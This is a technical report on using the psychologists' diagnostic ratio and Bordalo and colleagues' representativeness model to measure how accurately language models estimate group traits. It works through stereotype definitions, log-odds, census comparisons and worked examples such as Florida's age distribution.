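# Measuring language models' beliefs about groups with the diagnostic ratio

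## The question and the quantities it needs

Psychologists devised the diagnostic ratio to measure beliefs about groups of people. It divides the share of a group that a person thinks has some trait by the share of people in general that the person thinks has it. A ratio above one means that the person thinks the trait is more common in the group than among people in general. The same calculation works on a language model's output, because a model can also produce estimates of the share of a group that is rich, elderly or religious.

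When a language model describes one group as older than another, the difference may be real, exaggerated, understated or made up, and the wording of the answer doesn't show which. One theory from psychology and economics predicts exaggeration, at least in people. It holds that people judge a group by the traits that are more common in it than in some other group, and so overstate real differences. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, give the example of Florida, whose residents have a reputation for being elderly although only about 17% of them are. Old age comes to mind because it is the age bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applied this theory to language models. Whether the theory provides a sound way to measure their beliefs is a separate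 question, and answering it requires some definitions.

### What counts as a stereotype

Researchers have never agreed on what a stereotype is. In *The Psychology of Stereotyping*, Schneider (2004) finds no consensus among fourteen definitions published between 1935 and 1997. Some definitions require the belief to be inaccurate. Gordon Allport, for example, defined a stereotype in 1954 as an exaggerated belief. Others require only that the belief distinguish one class of people from others, whether or not it is accurate.

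According to Bordalo and colleagues, the disagreement about stereotypes is partly between disciplines. Economists have mostly treated stereotypes as rational guesses about a person based on the averages of that person's group. In the sociological tradition, they are false and derogatory generalizations that grow out of prejudice. Many social psychologists regard them as mental shortcuts that pick out real differences between groups but may exaggerate those differences.

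A neutral definition of "stereotype" works best for measurement. If the definition included error, nobody could call a belief a stereotype before checking it against data, and that checking is the whole task. Schneider defines stereotypes as "qualities perceived to be associated with particular groups or categories of people". Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018), in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, likewise define them as people's beliefs about groups and their members, true or false, flattering or not. The rest of this report uses the word in that sense.

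Only some stereotypes can be checked against data. Jussim and colleagues point out that we can check "most Dutch endorse legal use of marijuana", but not "I don't like the Dutch" or "girls should wear pink". Dislikes and prescriptions may do more damage than a wrong percentage, but there is no true value to compare them with.

### Shares, ratios and log-odds

Suppose 30% of the people in group A and 20% of the people in group B own a dog. Each percentage is a *share*, the fraction of a group that has the trait. The *base rate* is the share in the whole population. If A and B are the same size and together make up the whole population, the base rate is 25%.

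A trait can take several values, called *types*. Dog ownership has two types, owner and non-owner, while age might have five or six brackets. A group's *conditional distribution* is the share of each type among its members. It is called conditional because it applies only if a person belongs to the group. For group A, it is 30% owners and 70% non-owners.

A *likelihood ratio* is the share of a type in one group divided by its share in another. If 30% of group A and 20% of group B own dogs, the ratio for dog owners is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. We call it the *true ratio* when the shares come from real data and the *believed ratio* when they come from the answers of a person or a language model.

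Ratios have an awkward property. For non-owners the same two groups give 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875, so the difference looks large from one side and small from the other. *Log-odds* remove the asymmetry. The log-odds of a share are the natural logarithm of the share divided by one minus the share:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A share of 30% has log-odds of −0.85 and a share of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, so the gap is 0.54. For non-owners, the gap is −0.54. Log-odds also give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Going from 1% to 2% raises them by 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only 0.04.

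### In what sense a language model holds a belief

A language model takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The text that a user supplies is the *prompt*. To produce an answer, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The first draw may give "David" and the next "Fincher". A *sampled answer* is the result of one such run, and a second run on the same prompt may give a different answer. A *token probability* is the probability the model assigned to a token, whether or not the program drew it.

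Keeling and Street group the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence into three: asking it to state a number, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading the probability it gives a token such as "True". These methods also apply to beliefs about groups, because a share is also a probability. If 30% of group A own a dog, a randomly chosen member has a 0.30 chance of owning one. A model can express this belief by writing "30%", by answering "yes" in 30 of 100 runs when told to reply as a member of the group, or by giving the token "yes" a probability of 0.30, but the three methods may give different figures.

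The philosophers Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but that current techniques may fail to track them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a narrower point, that token probabilities measure how likely the next token is, not how strongly the model believes anything. "Yes" might get a low probability only because "yeah" gets a higher one.

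A more practical test is whether one answer helps to predict others. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 different requests about each of 1,500 cases. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which a player might be the hidden werewolf, and social science experiments with results to forecast. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers used some of a model's answers to infer its degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, one stated probability achieved more than 90% of that predictive success. Weaker models were much less coherent, and their decisions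 shifted when the same choice was worded differently.

That is fair support for taking a capable model's stated figures seriously, but it is indirect, since the test concerned single patients and games and not the make-up of groups. The figures also varied a good deal by chance. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to sample first, so a single answer is unreliable. With that caution, "belief" can be defined operationally as what a model states, samples or assigns probability to, leaving open whether anything more lies behind these outputs.

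### What every measurement needs

Jussim and colleagues write that to assess the accuracy of a stereotype, a researcher must establish the belief, find a criterion for it and compare the two. A finding that two groups differ is not evidence of how accurate anyone's beliefs are unless someone has also asked what people believe. Assessing beliefs about differences between groups has four requirements.

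- **A believed distribution:** the shares that the model gives for each type in the group under study, the *target group*.
- **A true distribution:** the same shares from a source that deserves trust. Jussim and colleagues mention census data, meta-analyses and surveys of representative samples. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) took its figures on politics, religion and income from such bodies as the Pew Research Center and Gallup.
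- **A comparison group:** the group against which the target group is set.
- **A score:** a rule that turns the believed and true figures into a number.

The comparison group is easy to overlook because everyday statements about groups leave it out. Schneider observes that nearly all homeless people have five toes on each foot, but nobody mentions this when describing them because everyone else does too. A description of a group usually implies a comparison with another group, and changing that other group changes the result. Dog ownership distinguishes group A from group B, with a true ratio of 1.5. If the comparison group is instead a group C in which 40% own dogs, group A's rate stays the same but the ratio falls to 0.75, so group A now stands out for its low rate of dog ownership.

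The choice of score also matters. Many studies of accuracy use a correlation, which shows whether beliefs rise and fall with the facts. A correlation cannot reveal exaggeration, because a model that tripled the true gap on every trait would still have a perfect correlation between its gaps and the real ones. Average closeness to the true shares cannot show whether a model has the gap right. If the true shares are 30% and 20%, a model that answers 25% for both groups misses the difference entirely, while a model that answers 35% and 25% gets the ten-point gap exactly right, yet both are five points off for each group.

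*Population Fidelity* (2026) compared language models with a baseline that gave every group the same central answer. The baseline was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 combinations of model run and questioning method. A score meant to detect stereotypes therefore has to measure the difference between groups directly.

### Five kinds of answer

With a true figure for each group, a model's answer about dog owners falls into one of five classes.

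| Kind of answer | True shares, A and B | Model's shares, A and B | Believed gap, A minus B | Believed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30%, 20% | 30%, 20% | 10 points | 1.50 |
| Exaggerated | 30%, 20% | 45%, 12% | 33 points | 3.75 |
| Compressed | 30%, 20% | 26%, 24% | 2 points | 1.08 |
| Reversed | 30%, 20% | 20%, 30% | −10 points | 0.67 |
| Invented | 25%, 25% | 30%, 20% | 10 points | 1.50 |

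Psychologists say a belief has a *kernel of truth* when the believed difference points the same way as the real one, even if its size is wrong. This is true of exaggerated and compressed answers but not of reversed or invented ones. The model's figures are identical in the accurate and the invented case, so we need the real data to tell them apart.

To apply the table's categories, a researcher has to decide how close to the data an answer must be to count as accurate, since no real answer matches exactly. The category also depends on whether the difference between groups is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The answer of 35% and 25% is accurate by the gap in points but slightly compressed by the ratio, which is 1.40 instead of 1.50.

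People make several of these errors. Schneider cites a 1936 study in which Armenian workers in Southern California had a reputation for dishonesty, although their legal records were generally better than the average worker's, so the belief reversed the real difference. He also cites 1942 work on the personalities people associate with first names. Those beliefs look invented, because any real difference is unlikely. He notes that some other beliefs understate the real difference.

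Language models also err in more than one direction. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had models answer survey questions in place of real respondents. Political views accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real people, but up to about 67% among simulated ones. This measure differs from a ratio of shares, but the result suggests heavy exaggeration. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found the opposite tendency in a similar task. The models made groups look more alike than they are, and flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups. A method for measuring these errors therefore needs to detect understated and reversed differences as well as exaggerated ones.

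### Scoring against data and scoring against equality

Most existing tests of social bias in language models don't use true figures about the groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 of these *bias benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test items that yield a score, and judged that 32 assume a fair model treats groups alike. Under that assumption, any gap between groups counts as bias.

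This rule gives odd results for the dog owners. The accurate, reversed and invented answers all contain a ten-point gap, so the rule rates them as equally biased. The compressed answer looks nearly fair, and a model that gave 25% for both groups would get a perfect score even though its answer is false. A score tied to real data instead compares each answer's gap with the true gap. It puts the accurate answer at zero, the exaggerated one 23 points too high and the compressed one 8 points too low.

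Equality is still the right standard for some questions. One benchmark that Wang and colleagues discuss tests whether a model would make the same hiring or lending decision for people who differ only in age, gender or race, and no population statistic could justify a gap there. Wang and colleagues call such tests normative, and they call tests with a factual answer descriptive. More than half of the 37 tests were neither. For example, a model had to complete a sentence such as "The woman worked as" without being told whether the completion should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be.

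In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the two demands separately. They asked models which group has the highest or lowest rate of, for example, crime or home ownership, and checked the answers against 19 US statistics. They also asked about individuals, such as which of four people a supermarket guard should least suspect of shoplifting, and wanted models not to choose any group more often than the others. They proved that a single set of answers cannot fully meet both standards, because always naming the correct group leaves no spread in the answers to that question, while spreading them evenly across groups reduces accuracy to chance.

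## The diagnostic ratio in psychology

Early stereotype researchers never asked people how common a trait was. In *Racial Stereotypes of One Hundred College Students* (1933), the psychologists Katz and Braly gave Princeton undergraduates a list of adjectives and asked which ones described each of ten ethnic and national groups. They counted an adjective as part of a group's stereotype if many students checked it for that group. According to Schneider, 78% of the students checked "scientific-minded" for Germans.

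That 78% is the share of students who checked the adjective. A student who checked it might have thought that nearly all Germans were scientific-minded, or only that the trait was slightly more common among Germans than among other nationalities. The students gave no estimate of how common it was, so their answers couldn't be checked against census figures. The checklist also couldn't measure one person's stereotype, since it defined stereotypes by agreement among respondents.

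### From adjectives to percentages

McCauley and Stitt addressed both problems in *An Individual and Quantitative Measure of Stereotypes* (1978). They asked each respondent four questions about a trait, for example:

- What percentage of Germans are industrious?
- What percentage of all the world's people are industrious?
- What percentage of industrious people are German?
- What percentage of the world's people are German?

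Dividing the first answer by the second gives the diagnostic ratio.

The last two questions served as a check on consistency. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, ties the four answers together:

share of Germans who are industrious = share of all people who are industrious × (share of industrious people who are German / share of all people who are German)

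In the previous section's example, groups A and B each make up half the population, and 30% of A and 20% of B own dogs. So 25% of all people own dogs, and 60% of the owners are in group A. Bayes' rule gives 25% × (60 / 50) = 30%, the correct percentage of group A that owns dogs. The fraction 60/50 and the diagnostic ratio, 30/25, both equal 1.2. They are always equal if a respondent's estimates are consistent.

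McCauley and Stitt found a correlation of 0.91 between the percentages people stated for Germans and the percentages that Bayes' rule implied from their other three answers. Ratios were above one for traits in the German stereotype, such as "nationalistic" and "industrious", and below one for traits outside it, such as "ignorant" and "impulsive". The correlation is evidence that people's answers are consistent with one another, but consistent answers can still be wrong, and a high correlation doesn't require the stated and implied percentages to match. Some combinations of answers imply impossible percentages. Someone who says that half of all people are industrious, that 40% of industrious people are German and that 10% of the world is German implies that 200% of Germans are industrious.

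McCauley, Stitt and Segal built on this approach in *Stereotyping* (1980), defining stereotypes as "those generalizations about a class of people that distinguish that class from others" and treating stereotyping as a form of prediction. On this view, learning that a person is German changes the estimated chance that the person is industrious, and the diagnostic ratio is the size of that change. In *First things first*, McCauley (1996) argued that information about a person's group and information about the individual are the same kind of information, and differ in Bayes' rule only in which comes first.

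A trait can therefore be part of a stereotype even if few members of the group have it. Schneider gives the example of bears. Few encounters with bears end in injury, but most people regard them as dangerous because they are more dangerous than other animals. Similarly, a trait has a high diagnostic ratio if 4% of a group have it but only 1% of everyone else do. Schneider left such distinctiveness out of the definition of a stereotype for simplicity, but thought the decision was a close call.

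### Black Americans and the census

McCauley and Stitt also tested whether stereotypes were accurate. They asked respondents about Black Americans and about Americans in general, choosing characteristics with official statistics, such as high school completion and unemployment. They could then compare each believed ratio with a true ratio from census data. If stereotypes exaggerate real differences, as Allport's definition requires, the believed ratios should have been further from one than the true ratios.

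They found no general exaggeration, and Schneider notes that some of the beliefs were less extreme than the data justified. In this report's terms, respondents had the direction right but compressed the difference. Schneider still thinks that most stereotypes are probably exaggerated. One study of a few countable characteristics doesn't settle that, but it shows that the ratio can detect understatement as well as exaggeration.

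However, a ratio may be compressed either because respondents believe the groups are more alike than they are or because they overestimate small percentages in general. Suppose the true shares are 10% and 4%, a ratio of 2.5, and a respondent adds ten points to both. The answers are then 20% and 14%, so the gap is still six points but the ratio has fallen to 1.43. People do tend to overestimate small shares of a population, so a ratio below the true one is weak evidence that they see the groups as too alike, unless the gap in percentage points has shrunk too.

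### Repeating the study

Between 2020 and 2022, psychologists at Michigan State University repeated the four-question design in three experiments with 2,652 participants, first students and then online workers. They asked about eight groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity or profession instead of Germans. The correlation between stated and implied percentages was about 0.8 in every experiment. Traits the researchers had chosen as stereotypical had average ratios between 1.13 and 1.20, and the other traits averaged between 0.77 and 0.87.

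Answers about Black people did not fit the pattern. In the first experiment, every favorable trait, including "loving" and "understanding", had a ratio above one, and every unfavorable trait had a ratio below one, even those that earlier research had listed as part of the stereotype. The researchers suspected that participants were avoiding unflattering answers. They tested this with a questionnaire on people's motivation to control prejudiced reactions, but its scores did not predict the split between favorable and unfavorable traits, so the cause remains uncertain. A believed ratio depends on what respondents are willing to state, so a low one may reflect reluctance to answer openly. The same caution applies to a language model trained to avoid giving offense.

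The choice of traits also mattered, because an outdated list can make a stereotype seem absent. For lesbians, the first experiment found no difference between stereotypical and other traits. The expected difference appeared after the researchers replaced the traits with ones that participants had named in their own words.

The consistency of people's answers may also vary with who is answering and which groups they judge. In *Stereotyping as Bayesian Inference among Black Adults in the U.S*, Mulwa and Triki asked 870 Black American adults similar questions and added stereotypes about White people and police officers. The correlation between stated and implied percentages was 0.34, compared with 0.64 in the earlier experiments when calculated the same way.

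### The ceiling

The denominator covers all people, including the group itself. If a trait becomes more common in the group, it also becomes more common among people in general, so the ratio rises proportionally less than it would if the denominator covered only non-members.

Let *s* be the group's share of the population and *R* the ratio of the trait's share among members to its share among non-members. If the trait's share among non-members is *q*, its share among members is *Rq* and its share among all people is *sRq* + (1 − *s*)*q*. Dividing the members' share by everyone's share cancels *q*:

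ratio against all people = R / (sR + 1 − s)

As *R* grows, this approaches 1/*s* and never exceeds it. A group that makes up half the population cannot have a ratio above 2, however distinctive it is. The table shows the effect for groups of three sizes.

| Ratio against non-members | Group is 50% of all people | Group is 12.5% | Group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.98 |
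| 4 | 1.60 | 2.91 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.71 | 9.17 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 8 | 100 |

The choice between all people and non-members as the comparison group matters most when a researcher compares stereotypes of groups that differ in size. Suppose that members are actually twice as likely as non-members to have a trait, but a respondent believes they are four times as likely. The ratio against all people nearly doubles, from 1.98 to 3.88, if the group makes up 1% of the population, but rises by only a fifth, from 1.33 to 1.60, if it makes up half. The same exaggeration therefore looks much milder for a large group, such as women, than for a small one, such as lawyers.

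Respondents can give inconsistent estimates that put the ratio above the ceiling. Someone who says that 90% of women and 30% of all people are gentle implies a ratio of 3. But if women are half the population and 90% of them are gentle, at least 45% of all people must be gentle. True figures from a single data set can't be inconsistent in this way, so part of an apparent exaggeration may come from poor arithmetic.

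Asking about two separate groups avoids the overlap. In *A Ratio Measure of Sex Stereotyping* (1987), Martin used people's estimates of the percentages of men and women with a trait, and did not use estimates for people in general. Economists also compare two separate groups when they use true ratios to predict people's beliefs.

### The asymmetry

The ratio also cannot rise far above 1 for a common trait, even when the two groups are separate, because no share can exceed 100%. If 80% of the comparison group have a trait, the ratio can be at most 1.25.

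The ratio is also asymmetric, as in the dog-owner example. If 20% of one group and 10% of another smoke, the ratio is 2 for smoking but 80/90, or 0.89, for not smoking. Studies of the same belief could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether they asked who smokes or who doesn't.

An *odds ratio* removes this discrepancy. The *odds* of a trait are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't. The odds of smoking are 20/80 = 0.25 in the first group and 10/90 = 0.11 in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. The odds ratio for not smoking is 0.44, which is 1/2.25. The logarithms of these two ratios, 0.81 and −0.81, are the gaps in log-odds introduced earlier.

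Logarithms also help with averaging. If one respondent gives a ratio of 2 and another gives 0.5, their beliefs are equal and opposite, yet the average ratio is 1.25. The average of the logarithms is zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.

The odds ratio is harder to interpret, though. It is 2.25 both for shares of 20% and 10%, where one group's share is twice the other's, and for shares of 90% and 80%, where it is only an eighth larger. Neither ratio can be calculated if the comparison group's share is zero, which also happens with language models' answers.

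### Reliability

A good measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when a researcher repeats it or uses comparable questions. In *Stereotyping and Contact with Social Groups* (1994), Biernat and Crandall found the diagnostic ratio less reliable than trait ratings, in which respondents mark on a scale how well a trait describes a group.

The ratio combines the errors in two estimates, and a small denominator magnifies them. Suppose a respondent's answers typically vary by two percentage points from one occasion to the next. If the two answers are around 60% and 50%, the ratio is about 1.2, and two-point errors in opposite directions keep it between 1.12 and 1.29. If the answers are around 10% and 5%, the ratio is about 2, but the same errors can produce anything from 1.14 (8/7) to 4 (12/3).

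Averaging over many respondents reduces this noise but loses some of the detail about individual beliefs that McCauley and Stitt wanted. Asking the same respondent again can also reduce it, and this is easier with a language model than with a person.

### Whether ratings measure the same thing

Trait ratings may not measure the same belief as the diagnostic ratio, so their greater reliability may not be a reason to prefer them. Krueger, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *Attribution and Categorization Effects in the Representation of Gender Stereotypes*, compared two accounts of what people mean when they call a trait typical of a group. One is that the trait is common in the group, and the other is that it is more common there than in another group. The second account is closer to the idea behind the diagnostic ratio.

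The researchers analyzed answers from 184 students, who estimated what percentage of women and what percentage of men had each of 12 traits. Each student also rated how typical the traits were of either women or men, on a scale from 1 to 9. For about half of the students, the question mentioned only the sex they were rating. The others rated women "compared with men", or men compared with women.

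When the question named only one sex, ratings were more than twice as strongly linked to the trait's believed frequency in that sex as to the believed difference between the sexes, with each link measured while holding the other factor constant. When the question asked for a comparison, the two links were equally strong. The average ratings were almost the same in both versions, with correlations of 0.97 or more, so the averages alone would not have revealed the change. Krueger and colleagues measured differences by subtraction, so this is not a direct test of the ratio, but it suggests that people who call a trait typical may not be comparing groups unless the question asks them to.

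Other judgments depend more on distinctiveness. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian point out that many more people would agree that "Asians are really good at math" than that "Asians are right-handed", even though they know that right-handedness is more common. The diagnostic ratio would not mark right-handedness as distinctive, since it is about equally common everywhere. Bian and Cimpian, however, regard such general statements as a separate type of belief, whose perceived truth doesn't depend on percentages alone.

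### What counts as accurate

A reliable ratio can mislead if the traits are badly chosen, even when it is compared with an accurate figure for the group. In 1993, Judd and Park distinguished three ways beliefs about a group can be inaccurate. *Stereotypic inaccuracy* means seeing the group as more, or less, like its stereotype than it is. *Valence inaccuracy* means seeing it as better or worse than it is. *Dispersion inaccuracy* means seeing its members as more alike, or more varied, than they are.

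A favorable view of a group is easy to confuse with a tendency to exaggerate or compress its stereotype. Suppose that 40% of group A and 30% of group B are friendly, that the same percentages are untidy, and that both traits belong to the stereotype of group A. A respondent who likes group A says that 50% of its members are friendly and 30% are untidy, and gives the correct percentages for group B. The believed ratio for friendliness is 1.67, against a true ratio of 1.33, so the respondent appears to exaggerate. For untidiness the believed ratio is 1, so the respondent appears to miss the difference. But the believed gap averages ten points over the two traits, the same as the true gap, so the respondent favors group A without exaggerating or compressing its stereotype overall.

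Judd and Park's remedy, which they called a full-accuracy design, requires both favorable and unfavorable traits, including some that fit the group's stereotype and some that contradict it, with true figures for all of them. Measuring beliefs about how much a group's members vary requires more than an estimate of the share who have a single yes-or-no trait. A respondent might know a group's average income but think nearly everyone earns close to it, and only estimates for several income brackets would reveal this error.

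## The economic model of exaggerated group differences

McCauley and Stitt calculated the diagnostic ratio from people's estimates to describe those people's beliefs. Bordalo and colleagues calculate it from true data and use it to predict how beliefs will depart from the data. For example, 17.4% of Florida's residents are 65 or older, compared with 13.1% of the US population, so the true ratio is 1.33. In the model, people overestimate how common old age is in Florida because it is more common there than elsewhere.

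### Between accurate beliefs and prejudice

The model falls between the economists' and the sociologists' views of stereotypes. The economists' theory, *statistical discrimination*, goes back to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow. It assumes that people know each group's averages correctly, though individuals may still suffer when others judge them by those averages. Bordalo and colleagues object that many common beliefs about groups are wrong. For instance, people think of the Irish as red-haired, but only about 10% of them are.

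The sociological view, which treats stereotypes as false and derogatory, has trouble explaining why some are accurate ("the Dutch are tall"), why some are flattering ("Asians are good at math"), and why they change. For example, Americans stereotyped Jews as uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as high achievers at the start of the twenty-first. Bordalo and colleagues accept that a history of mistreatment may explain some stereotypes, but their model has no term for prejudice. It predicts that even a person with no feelings about Floridians will overestimate their age.

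### From true ratios to distorted beliefs

The model builds on the *representativeness heuristic*, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. They considered a trait representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a relevant comparison group. Bordalo and colleagues define the *representativeness* of a type as its true ratio, the target group's share divided by the comparison group's. This sense differs from that in "representative sample", which means a sample that mirrors a population. Like the diagnostic ratio, the measure gives most weight to differences in rare types. A five-point difference gives a ratio of 6 when the shares are 6% and 1%, but only 1.1 when they are 55% and 50%.

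The model assumes that people hold the correct shares in memory but recall them unevenly. Distinctive types come to mind first and get too much weight. The believed share of a type is its true share times a weight, divided by the sum of these products over all types:

believed share = (true share × weight) / sum over all types of (true share × weight)

The division makes the believed shares add up to 100%. The weights depend only on the true ratios. Raising a type's ratio can't lower its own weight or raise any other type's weight. If all the types have the same ratio, they get equal weights and the belief is accurate.

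Bordalo and colleagues think that people estimating the share of Irish people who have red hair start from an easier question, which hair color sets the Irish apart, and let the answer influence their estimate. They reject the simpler explanation that people confuse this share with the share of red-haired people who are Irish (the first and third of McCauley and Stitt's four questions). The second share is very small because the Irish are a tiny fraction of the world's population, so people who confused the two would underestimate red hair among the Irish.

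### Three weighting rules

Many formulas for the weights would satisfy these conditions. Bordalo and colleagues describe three.

- **Keeping only the top-ranked types.** People recall the *d* types with the highest ratios, in their true proportions, and give the others a share of zero. They don't consider the other types impossible, but fail to think of them.
- **Discounting by rank.** The type with the highest ratio has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. A type of rank *r* gets the weight δ^*r*, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.8, each type gets 80% of the weight of the type ranked just above it.
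- **Weighting by the ratio itself.** The weight is the true ratio to the power θ (theta), which is zero or more. If θ is zero, every weight is 1 and beliefs are accurate, as in statistical discrimination. The higher θ is, the more the ratios distort beliefs.

The following table applies each rule to the ages of Floridians. The true shares are the 2010 census figures that Bordalo and colleagues used, and the values of *d*, δ and θ are illustrative.

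| Age | Florida, true | US, true | True ratio | Believed, top two types only | Believed, δ = 0.8 | Believed, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 0% | 17.2% | 21.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 0% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 60.8% | 30.2% | 27.1% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 39.2% | 24.3% | 22.6% |

All three rules raise the share of elderly people, but by very different amounts. The first rule has the largest effect because it removes everyone under 45, more than half of Florida's population. The second rule, which uses only the order of the ratios, raises the 45–64 bracket by three points, although that bracket is hardly more common in Florida than elsewhere. The third rule leaves that bracket almost unchanged.

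The third rule is the most convenient for checking a person's or a language model's percentages. It takes the size of each ratio into account and has a single adjustable number. But like the diagnostic ratio, it is undefined if the comparison group's share is zero.

Even under this rule, people overestimate a type only if its weight exceeds the average weight in the target group, which is 1.02 in the Florida example. They would slightly underestimate the share of an age bracket with a ratio of 1.01, even though that ratio is above 1. With more than two types, the model predicts that beliefs tilt toward the most distinctive ones, not that people exaggerate every difference.

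### When the most distinctive type is an unlikely one

Bordalo and colleagues call the type with the highest ratio the group's *exemplar*. An exemplar represents the group accurately if it is also common in the group. Their first proposition covers two extreme cases.

When both groups rank the types in the same order from most to least common, the exemplar of at least one group is not its most common type. One group's ratios are the inverse of the other's, so the most distinctive type of one group is the least distinctive of the other. The most common type, which the groups share, therefore can't be the most distinctive type of both.

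Bordalo and colleagues illustrate this with a 2012 Gallup poll on human origins.

| Belief | Republicans | Democrats | Ratio, Republicans to Democrats | Ratio, Democrats to Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God created humans in their present form | 58% | 41% | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Humans evolved with God's guidance | 31% | 32% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Humans evolved without God | 5% | 19% | 0.26 | 3.80 |

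The three beliefs have the same order of popularity in both parties. Creationism is Republicans' most distinctive belief and also their most common one, so the stereotype of the creationist Republican is fairly accurate. Democrats' most distinctive belief is evolution without God, but fewer than one in five Democrats hold it, and more than twice as many are creationists.

In the other extreme case, the types from most to least common in one group are in the reverse order in the other, and each group's exemplar is its most common type. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of blond Swedes and dark-haired Europeans. The model therefore predicts that exemplars will mislead most when groups are broadly similar and differ mainly in rare types.

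### Differences in average and in spread

Some traits, such as age or income, have types with a natural order. The second proposition applies when the true ratio rises steadily along the scale, as it does for age in Florida, from 0.89 in the youngest bracket to 1.33 in the oldest. People will then overestimate the higher group's average and underestimate the other's, so the difference they believe in is in the right direction but too large. This holds for every weighting rule that meets the model's conditions, as long as the weights are not all equal.

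The researchers apply the model to the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test. In 2013, men averaged 531 points out of 800 and women 499, and the two distributions largely overlapped. But men were twice as likely as women to get a perfect score. According to the model, high scorers come to mind too easily when people think of men, so people overestimate the gap between the averages. If a ratio rises along part of the scale and falls along another, the proposition doesn't guarantee that people will exaggerate the difference.

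The third proposition concerns groups with the same average but a different spread. Suppose a test has three possible results, low, middle and high. In group A, 25% of people score low, 50% middle and 25% high. In group B, 20% score low, 60% middle and 20% high. Both extremes are distinctive of group A, with ratios of 1.25, and the middle is distinctive of group B. With θ = 1, the believed shares are 30%, 40% and 30% for group A and about 15%, 69% and 15% for group B. People get both averages right but exaggerate the difference in spread.

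A score based only on averages would miss this error. In the example, members of group B seem more alike than they are, but members of group A seem more varied, which contradicts the common view that stereotypes always make the members of a group seem more alike.

### How far apart the believed averages move

The second proposition gives the direction of the error but not its size. For groups that are nearly identical, Bordalo and colleagues derive an approximate formula that holds for any smooth weighting rule:

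believed mean of the target group = (1 + γ) × its true mean − γ × true mean of the comparison group

Here γ (gamma) is a positive constant that depends on how strongly the weights respond to the ratios. People believe the group's mean is farther from the other group's mean than it really is, by γ times the true difference between the two.

The same formula gives the belief about the comparison group if the two groups switch places. Subtracting one belief from the other shows what happens to the gap:

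believed gap = (1 + 2γ) × true gap

The gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2γ, not 1 + γ, because both means move. Suppose one group averages 5 on a seven-point scale and another averages 3. If γ is 0.25, each mean moves by half a point, so the believed means are 5.5 and 2.5. The gap grows from two points to three, a factor of 1.5.

If the weights are ratios to the power θ, then γ equals θ for nearly identical groups, as Bordalo and colleagues' proof implies. The Florida data show how good this approximation is. If the typical ages in the four brackets are 10, 32, 55 and 75, the average age is 40.4 in Florida and 37.8 in the United States. With γ = 1, the formula gives a believed average of 43.0 for Florida, compared with 43.3 from the believed shares in the last column of the age table.

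The formula is exact, with γ equal to θ, when both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The believed curve then shifts without changing width. If people recall only the most distinctive part of a bell curve, the believed average still shifts in the same direction, but the curve also becomes narrower. Two weighting rules can therefore shift the believed average in the same direction but have different effects on how varied the group seems.

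The formula works badly for groups that are far apart, especially when the scale has limits. A share is an average on such a scale, where people with the trait count as 1 and everyone else counts as 0, so it cannot exceed 100%. But if the true shares are 80% and 40% and γ is 1, the formula gives a believed share of 120% for the first group.

### The two-type case

For a trait with two types, such as elderly and not elderly, weighting by the true ratio raised to the power θ gives an exact result that avoids this problem. Let *p* be the true share of elderly people in the target group and *q* their share in the comparison group. The true ratio is *p*/*q* for the elderly and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) for everyone else.

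To find the believed odds, divide the believed share of elderly people by the believed share of everyone else. Both shares have the same denominator, so it cancels:

believed odds = [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (p / q) / ( (1 − p) / (1 − q) ) ]^θ

The second bracket is the odds ratio from the previous section. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and the power into a multiplication:

believed log-odds of the target group = (1 + θ) × its true log-odds − θ × true log-odds of the comparison group

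This has the same form as the formula for means, with log-odds in place of averages, but it holds however different the groups are. Switching the groups and subtracting gives the gap:

believed gap in log-odds = (1 + 2θ) × true gap in log-odds

With true shares of 80% and 40% and θ = 1, the believed shares are 96% and 10%. Believed shares always stay between 0% and 100%.

In the Florida example, the true shares are about 17% for Florida and 13% for the United States, and their log-odds are −1.586 and −1.901. With θ = 1, the believed log-odds for Florida are 2 × (−1.586) + 1.901 = −1.271, or a share of about 22%. For the United States they are 2 × (−1.901) + 1.586 = −2.216, or about 10%. The gap triples in log-odds, from 0.315 to 0.945, and roughly triples in percentage points, from 4 to 12.

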